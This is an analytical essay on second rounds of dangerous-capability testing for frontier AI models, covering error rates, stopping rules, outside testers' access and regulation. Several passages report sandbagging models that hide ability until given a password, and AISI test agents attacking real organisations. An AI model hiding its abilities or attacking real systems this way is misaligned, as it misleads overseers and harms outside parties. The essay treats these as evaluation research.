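In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects some items from a manufactured lot to decide whether to accept the rest. This is the best comparison for the decision at a capability threshold, because the buyer sets the rule in advance and can calculate how often it will be wrong. Suppose the rule is to inspect 100 items and accept a large lot only if none is defective. A lot with 3% defective items will pass about 5% of the time, and one with 1% will pass about 37% of the time. A buyer who finds 37% too high can inspect more items. Some plans include a second sample when the first is inconclusive, which resembles confirmatory testing.

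AI testers could likewise set the decision rule before they see the results. The error rates are harder to carry over because they depend on drawing items at random from a known lot. A buyer can also usually tolerate a few defective items, while a single dangerous capability may change the decision about a whole model.

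## What can a second round of testing correct?

Testers can use a second round to look harder for capabilities they may have missed in a model that passed, or to check whether an alarm in the first round was false. Only retesting models that passed corrects under-sampling, because a missed capability raises no alarm.

Doctors retest both positive and negative results. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, explain that doctors confirm positive results for HIV, but in tuberculosis screening they may retest suspected cases whose first result was negative. Doctors also use confirmatory prostate biopsies to check reassuring results. Retesting positives is usually cheaper. In one of Pokharel and colleagues' simulations, a fifth of 100,000 people had COVID-19 and everyone took a rapid test. Retesting the positives took 16,400 laboratory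 tests, compared with 83,600 for retesting the negatives, but it left 7,400 infected people undetected rather than 600.

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a similar follow-up to worrying benchmark results. Guided by those results, an outside firm had three experts score the model's answers to 120 biology prompts. The firm concluded that the model had an ability necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. A developer that orders such a review only when a benchmark score looks high won't catch abilities the benchmark missed.

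### Two passes in a row

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and a test flags 70% of those models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the others (its specificity). These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones for AI tests.

In the first round, 60 capable models pass, along with 760 of the other 800. A model that passes has a 60 in 820 chance of being capable, or about 7%. If testers give those 820 models a second, independent test of the same quality, 18 capable models and 722 others pass again. The chance that a model passing both tests is capable falls to 18 in 740, or about 2.4%.

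Suppose the second round misses every capability that the first one missed. All 60 capable models pass again, and the chance stays at 7% to 8%, depending on whether the false alarms repeat too. A developer that assumed the rounds were independent would estimate the risk at about a third of its true value.

Most pairs of tests probably fall between these extremes. If both tests have sensitivity s and their results have correlation ρ among capable models, the second test finds a share s × (1 − ρ) of the capable models that the first missed.

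| Correlation between rounds | Missed models the second round finds | Chance of capability after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 7.7% |

(The last column treats false alarms as independent.)

Repeating a test can help much less than the assumption of independence predicts. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, examined patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers. Two independent tests of that quality should catch 99%, but the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so the pair still caught 90%. The second test also flagged another 48 people who didn't have cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that a repeat test can add false alarms without finding any more cancers.

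A weaker test can therefore be better for a second round if it fails for different reasons than the first. In the example, an independent test with 50% sensitivity would leave a 4% chance of a missed capability, compared with 5.1% for a test with 70% sensitivity and a correlation of 0.5.

### Should a developer act on one alarm or wait for two?

The same invented figures show what happens if testers run both rounds on all 1,000 models, independently.

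| Rule | Capable models flagged (of 200) | Other models flagged (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the first test alone | 140 (70%) | 40 (5%) |
| Act if either test raises an alarm | 182 (91%) | 78 (about 10%) |
| Act only if both raise an alarm | 98 (49%) | 2 (0.25%) |

Under the last rule, a developer acts on a warning only if a second test confirms it. Compared with acting on the first test alone, this spares 38 harmless models from unnecessary safeguards but releases 42 additional dangerous ones without safeguards. A model that raises an alarm on the first test and passes the second still has a 42 in 80 (about 53%) chance of being dangerous. If the second test had 95% sensitivity, that chance would fall to about 16%, still more than double the 7% for a model that passed the first test.

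These figures would change if the tests overlapped, but only within limits that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* sets out. Acting on either alarm would flag at most 10% of the harmless models here, which is the sum of the two false-alarm rates. Requiring both alarms would flag between 40% and 70% of the capable models, where 70% is the share that one test finds by itself.

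The right rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. Kaur shows that if releasing an unsafe model is L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to L. In the example, one pass is enough if L is 10, two independent passes if L is 20, and three are needed if L is 100. A developer that releases a model after one alarm and one pass acts as though a dangerous release were less harmful than an unnecessary delay.

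After a first alarm, developers can restrict the model while they test it again, then lift the restriction if the alarm turns out to be false.

### Matching the second round to the error

If the model can sometimes solve a task, more attempts correct a success rate that was too low or too high by chance. They won't help much if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as a missing tool.

Letting the model submit more than one answer in each attempt corrects a related error. McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmission added from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. It added 14 points on HealthBench, where a much larger token budget had added almost nothing. Three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but TerminalBench took fourteen when the model got no feedback. A second round that allowed only three answers per attempt would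 therefore correct most of this error on some tests but less on others.

A larger token budget can help only attempts that ran out of tokens, and not all of those. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one model ran out in 19% of its failed attempts on Cybench. Raising the limit to 5 million made little difference. Another model seemed to use up its budget without making progress. Doubling the limit is a small increase compared with AISI's twentyfold ones, so these results don't rule out gains at much larger budgets.

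Extra spending may also matter less in defensive work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending. But on BOTS v1, which tests how well models investigate attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest while using about a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models. The BOTS v1 result compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget would help any one of them.

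Harder tasks correct a ceiling effect, where the model solves nearly everything in the suite. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests just beyond what models are known to do, which track steady progress, and tests of much more severe dangers, which limit how long a sudden jump in capability could go unnoticed.

Another team's scaffold can correct weaknesses in the first team's methods. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes two hacking competitions that researchers opened to teams running AI systems. The best AI teams placed in the top 5% of 400 teams in one contest and the top 10% of 8,000 in the other. Prizes for the AI teams totalled $7,500. This is good evidence that outsiders can get strong results from AI at low cost to the organisers. It doesn't show how much a developer's own team would have missed. Measuring that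 would require both groups to test the same model on the same tasks.

Fine-tuning can correct refusals and some kinds of deliberate underperformance. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, test each release candidate alongside an "abliterated" version, altered so that it no longer refuses. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that this lets them check for dangerous capabilities separately from the model's willingness to use them. Removing refusals may not be enough if a model is hiding an ability. In the sandbagging exercise that Taylor and colleagues describe, testers also needed a correct example of the test task.

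Human trials correct mistakes about how much a model helps people. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) points out that they can't replace tests of a model acting on its own, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that achieves more than the attacker could by chatting with the model. A second trial would have to be much larger than the one with 153 novices. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubled the rate to 10%.

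Retesting a model after tools improve corrects for methods that did not exist during the first test. Testers need to try new scaffolds on models already in use, not just on the next release. Otherwise the recorded result will understate what users can get out of the same model.

### What no amount of retesting corrects

None of these tests can reveal a threat that nobody has thought to test for. Suppose 20 of the 200 capable models are dangerous in a way that none of the tests cover. Those 20 will pass every round, so even after many passes, the chance that a model is dangerous will be at least 20 in 820, or about 2.4%.

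A rare kind of request can cause the same problem, even if it is on the testers' list. Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of inputs puts no limit on harm from a different mix, unless testers can justify some link between the two. For example, a model might give dangerous help only with one kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of the prompts testers draw from but 90% of what attackers ask. If testers draw 520 prompts at random, they have a 59% chance of including none of that kind. Finding out what attackers ask would help much more than drawing more prompts from the same source, which would help only slowly.

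A better test of the model also can't show how much damage an attack would do, because that depends on defenders, the attackers' other resources and how quickly people respond.

### Making the second round independent

Two rounds are more likely to fail for different reasons if they use different tasks and testers. Kaur says an independent replication should use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the earlier run. By this standard, an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

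A second round of testing will probably miss some of the same problems as the first if its new questions come from similar sources. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user questions. The prompts within the sets were about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. But the real questions came from ordinary conversations, so actual attacks may resemble the public sets more closely.

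If the two teams are completely separate, the second may waste time repeating mistakes that the first had already diagnosed. As a compromise, the second team could begin without seeing the first team's prompts or results, then read the transcripts and target whatever seems to have held the model back. Its early results would be more independent, and its later tests would make better use of what the testers already know.

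### Fixing the plan and the stopping rule

Testers should decide before the second round what will count as an alarm and when they will stop. Otherwise a developer can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. If a test has 70% sensitivity, a capable model has a 30% chance of passing a single round. If the developer runs up to three independent rounds and releases the model after any pass, the chance of releasing a capable model is about 66%.

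Kaur recommends publishing in advance the categories of harm, the rates that the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. AISI's checklist for its own elicitation experiments includes choosing a suitable baseline and running a pilot study. AISI researchers also report failed methods so that other teams don't repeat them. A pilot study is especially useful before a confirmatory round because testers can fix a broken tool or a confusing prompt before the results count.

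A stopping rule can set a fixed number of attempts or depend on how often testers are still finding something new. *STADS* (2018) applies Good–Turing estimation to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. The chance that the next test reveals a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If six kinds of successful attack have each appeared exactly once in 400 attempts, the chance is about 6 in 400, or 1.5%. Testers could agree beforehand to stop when this figure falls below a chosen level.

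Checking a risk estimate repeatedly during testing makes it less reliable, because testers may stop during a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The bound is meant to hold whenever testers stop. To check the method, the researchers simulated 1,000 evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961. They knew how often each kind of failure occurred in the collection, so they could compare the bound with the true chance. Such a bound applies only to cases like those the testers are sampling, so it does not cover an attacker who tries something quite different.

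### Planting capabilities to check the test

To estimate a test's sensitivity, researchers need models they know have the capability. Kaur calls these positive controls and says laboratories often build them but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that figure, nobody can say how reassuring a pass should be.

The sandbagging exercise is a good example of how to build such controls. Each underperforming model had a password as its trigger. When given the password, the model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant over 100 questions. The password could not hint at how to do the task. These rules ensured that each underperforming model had more ability than it showed without the password. The exercise also included normal models, which researchers need in order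 to measure false alarms.

Estimating sensitivity precisely takes many planted models. If a test detects the capability in all ten planted models, its sensitivity could be as low as about 74%, with 95% confidence. If it detects the capability in 14 of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The estimate may also be too high for a new model whose capability is hidden in a different way, so testers should plant several kinds of weakness and obstacle.

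Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is safe if the test flags most safe models, even if it also flags most dangerous ones. Suppose it flags 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones. One pass would make the odds that the model is safe only 1.5 times higher. Five independent passes would make them about 7.6 times higher, which is still weaker evidence than one pass of a test that flagged 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones.

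### Time and cost

One objection is that broader testing takes too long and costs too much. In the invented example, testers would have to retest 820 models to find 42 capable ones, which is about 20 retests per capable model found. If the correlation between rounds were 0.5, they would need about 39 retests per capable model. They would also have to deal with 38 new false alarms. Retesting every model could well be a poor use of scarce staff.

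Developers don't have to retest every model equally. If only 1% of models of a certain kind have the capability, a model that passes one test with the same sensitivity and specificity has about a 0.3% chance of having it. Models close to a threshold, or with much stronger general abilities than their predecessors, deserve more testing.

The objection to adding more prompts is correct for very rare harms. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 0.01% from one of 0.005% would then take about 92,000 clean results. Skilled testing could take much less work. If testers succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, as in Kaur's earlier illustration, one failed campaign would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean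 prompts would for a harm rate of 0.1%. A developer would have to measure its own testers' success rates before relying on skilled testing to replace that many prompts.

A developer with too little time for testing can also set its threshold lower, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests. If safeguards should apply at a true score of 60%, and testers think better methods could add up to 15 points, they can treat a measured score of 45% as an alarm. This saves testing time but causes more false alarms, and it works only if the 15-point allowance is large enough.

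### When to stop

A developer can stop broadening its tests once it has reduced the chance of a missed capability to a level it has agreed to accept, even though testers can always try one more prompt or scaffold. In the example, three independent passes would bring that chance down to about 0.8%. Once the remaining risk comes mostly from threats that the tests don't cover, further rounds of the same tests add little.

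Testing can then pause until something changes, such as a better scaffold, a new version of the model, or evidence that someone has misused it. The developer should name these triggers in advance and keep access to the old version to rerun the tests.

### Ordinary users and determined attackers

Strong elicitation can overstate what an ordinary user could do, since most users won't train a model on hacking tasks or spend weeks building a scaffold. If the threat is a novice seeking help in a laboratory, a human trial would be better evidence than a fine-tuned model's score. But a few well-funded criminal groups may matter more than millions of ordinary users, and to judge whether a model could help such a group, a developer needs to know what the group could achieve with it.

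Testers can avoid much of the disagreement by reporting results for several kinds of user. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at large budgets show what well-resourced attackers might achieve, while scores at small budgets show how accessible the capability is. The developer may need different safeguards for a model that succeeds only after expensive training than for one that succeeds with a plain prompt.

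The gap between these users can also shrink after release. Once an expert publishes a working scaffold, people with much less skill can run it, so a test result that at first applied only to the best-equipped attackers may later apply to many more people.

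## Who runs broader tests now, and with what time and access?

For most models, the developer decides whether to have a second round of tests and who will run it. Twenty companies have agreed to publish policies on how they manage severe risks, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some of these policies divide testing into a first stage that takes few resources and a more thorough second stage. Usually a worrying result triggers the second stage, so a model that scores low on the first tests may never reach it.

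### What triggers the second stage

OpenAI calls its first stage of testing "scalable evaluations". These are automated tests with indicator scores that OpenAI sets in advance, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a capability threshold. The second stage, the "deep dive", can include experts and outside researchers, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the first results and can ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence. OpenAI's framework doesn't require a deep dive for a model that scores low.

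Google DeepMind runs "early-warning evaluations" and sets their alert thresholds below the critical capability level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one critical level of cyber capability. Google DeepMind judged that the model was still below the critical level but that a revision in the next few months might reach it, and brought forward its work on safeguards. The margin is meant to allow for progress between tests. It also gives some protection if the first test scored a model slightly too low, but none if that test missed most of what the model could do.

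G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, starts with public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model known to be clearly below a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. If the preliminary evaluations can't rule out a dangerous capability, it runs in-depth evaluations with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Relying on the comparison with another company's model saves a small developer a lot of work, but if that company's testers missed something, G42 will repeat their mistake.

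Anthropic's 2025 policy, since rewritten, came closest to requiring a recheck of a passing result. It required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully tested. A model met that condition if it had either a fourfold increase in effective computing, which counts both the computing used in training and improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Those six months of improvements could trigger a new assessment even if nothing in the earlier results had caused concern.

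Developers also now test the same model at several points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which the company trains a model in isolation, then lets employees use it, then releases it. A model needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage. Testers therefore have further chances to find a capability missed at the first stage, but they will tend to miss the same things if each review relies on similar tasks and scaffolds.

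### How outsiders judge the schemes

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%.

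Even that ideal company would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers testing and its lowest score of the four. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified, and more rounds of the same tests can't correct a failure to look for them. The researchers also found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often left important decisions to the company.

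These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A developer might test thoroughly without promising to, or promise a lot and test badly. The scoring also involved judgement, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their results are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't predict when developers will run a second round of tests than that developers don't run one.

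Critics of the evaluation reports that developers published in 2025 complained more directly that the results often didn't support the conclusions. OpenAI said several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat the expert baseline on most of those tests, but OpenAI didn't say what result would have put the model over the threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human experts' scores.

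The critics also thought developers had not tried hard enough to get good results from their models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic recorded 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had previously obtained 0.51 from the older version on the same tasks, which exceeded Anthropic's score by ten times the difference between the two models. Google DeepMind once raised a score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. The critics chose these examples, so they don't show how large the gap usually is.

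Later system cards address some of this. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a provisional threshold beside the score on at least one of its biology tests, so readers can debate whether the margin is wide enough. They could seldom do that with the 2025 reports. Developers have also begun to make similar criticisms themselves. Business Standard reported that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use.

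### A few days and a shared connection

Outside testers could provide a more independent second round, but they often have too little time. Some said in July 2026 that they were getting days with a new model where they used to get weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it, so they soon reach the limit and can't run large tests before release.

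To see what this does to a test, suppose a connection handles 2 million tokens a minute. Running day and night, it would process about 20 billion tokens in a week. That is just enough for one team to run AISI's capture-the-flag suite, which can use nearly 18 billion. Four teams sharing the connection equally would have about 5 billion tokens each, and to finish the suite they might have to lower the limit from 50 million tokens per attempt to about 14 million. They could then miss much of the 8% or so of tasks that models solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. (Many attempts end early, so this is close to the worst case.)

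Short access also leaves too little time for the slow parts of a second round of testing. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per run on AISI's Zero Energy range. Testers can run many copies at once, but they have to read the results, fix the scaffold and try again in sequence. Three consecutive runs of that length would fit in a week, leaving less than two days for all the reading and fixing.

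Harder tasks also cost money. Axios reports that EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark using serious flaws that nobody had published. Its chief executive said hackers can charge $50,000 to $100,000 for one such flaw, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, but an agent doing that could easily end up attacking somebody's real system.

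Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. That makes it hard for a tester to refuse to draw conclusions from three days of testing.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing the access outside testers receive.

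| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning | Minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see the probabilities the model gives to possible words, and fine-tune it on their own data | Substantial information, such as how the developer ran its tests and on how many tasks | A large jump in capability |
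| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Comprehensive information, including full internal test reports | A step change, or a release that depends on the test results |

The difference between the first two access levels matters a great deal for under-sampling. In the sandbagging exercise, testers restored hidden ability by training the models on a single correct example. A team with AL1 access couldn't have done that, however many prompts it tried. It could still avoid mistaking refusals for inability by using a helpful-only model, which Charnock and colleagues class as black-box access.

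Short test periods limit what testers can do with their access. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. Permission to fine-tune a model is of little use to a team without time to prepare the data. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week.

Developers have reasons to limit testers' access and time. Testers who see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and their records of how they got round its safeguards would help an attacker who stole them. A longer test also takes up more staff time, and the developer may change the model so much before it ends that the results describe a different version from the one released. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the security risk by keeping the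 model on their own servers and giving testers temporary accounts. That seems plausible, since other industries do something similar with auditors. But the researchers don't measure how many additional capabilities testers find at each level of access.

OpenAI began a more generous arrangement in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these outside assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, and can talk to OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, or about 520 person-days, compared with 30 for the same team in a single week.

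Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of that. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. The first assessments focus on whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it. They could improve a later capability test, for instance by revealing that a model was holding back, but they do not retest capabilities.

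### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Under the Code, published in July 2025, developers should elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as realistic misusers could. They should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

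Charnock and colleagues report that, under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a quarter of that time. The Code is much less clear about access. It calls for "appropriate" access, which could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their three levels of access. On their unofficial reading, a developer could meet the lowest standard while giving testers only prompts, outputs and minimal information.

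Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining these developers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, a power that voluntary testers lack.

California's SB 53 relies on companies' own promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. If a developer promised a second round of testing "as appropriate", it would be hard to show that it had broken that promise, so the law may discourage firm commitments as well as enforce them.

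### Government testers

Britain's AISI depends on voluntary agreements, and their limits became clear in September 2026. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models.

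AISI did not test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before it launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests on an Anthropic model. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its launch, and in October the minister responsible said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

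An American review can't fully replace a British one, because AISI has its own private tasks and ranges and may find things that another team's tests miss. AISI also publishes many of its results, which its American counterpart no longer does. If the two governments test one after the other, the second will have less time unless the developer delays the release.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents attacked real people and organisations during a test. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations, with real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting access makes the tests safer and removes one way for models to find published answers, but it could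 lower the scores of models that would use the internet well in an attack.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out the technical practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need. It says that risks now appear earlier, during development, and that best practice could later inform formal standards. AISI is not asking for mandatory requirements, and American guidance is also voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices for containing and reporting incidents in which agents break the rules of a test or training run. These practices don't specify how hard developers should look for a capability.

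### Acting without confirmation

If a developer lacks the time for a second round of tests, it can treat a model as over a capability threshold because its existing tests cannot rule the capability out. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before deciding whether the model needed them. OpenAI did the same for biology with ChatGPT agent two months later.

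OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities less than a month after saying it couldn't rule that level out. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary, but the company was already strengthening the security of its research systems and its monitoring of models' reasoning. An outside test of 20 business days starting that day would have ended in mid-September, well after the launch.

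The precaution turned out to be justified, but one case can't show how often such alarms are false. It is also hard to tell how much of the extra security was due to Astra's test results, because OpenAI was responding at the same time to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The case for restricting flagged models before a second round of testing is finished is that people could otherwise be using dangerous ones in the meantime. In the invented example of 1,000 models, the first test flags 140 capable models and 40 harmless ones. Suppose the second round takes four weeks. Restricting all 180 during that time would put 40 harmless models under unnecessary safeguards, while releasing them all without restrictions would give users access to 140 dangerous ones. But restricting flagged models does nothing about the 60 capable models that the first test missed.

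Restricting one function and releasing the rest, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cyber functions, is less disruptive than holding back a whole model. It still takes those functions away from people who would have used them to defend their networks. OpenAI says that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also acknowledged that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. Neither decision was simply a response to an uncertain capability test, so they illustrate the drawbacks of delay in general more than those of waiting because a test was uncertain. OpenAI wants common standards for the industry, partly so that cautious developers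 don't fall behind.

"Cannot rule out" is a usable rule only if some test result would rule the capability out. Anyone who believes, as Barnett and Thiergart do, that tests can't set an upper bound on a model's capabilities could say "cannot rule out" about every model. A developer therefore has to state before testing how low the score must be, and how much effort testers must put into raising it, for the model to count as below the threshold.

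Such a rule might have changed OpenAI's decision about Astra in biology. If the company had treated any score within 0.08 of a threshold as too close to rule out, it would have flagged Astra's result on the virus-shell test (0.528 against a threshold of 0.600). Whether 0.08 is a sensible margin depends on how much the score could have risen with better elicitation, and a second round of testing is the best way to find out.
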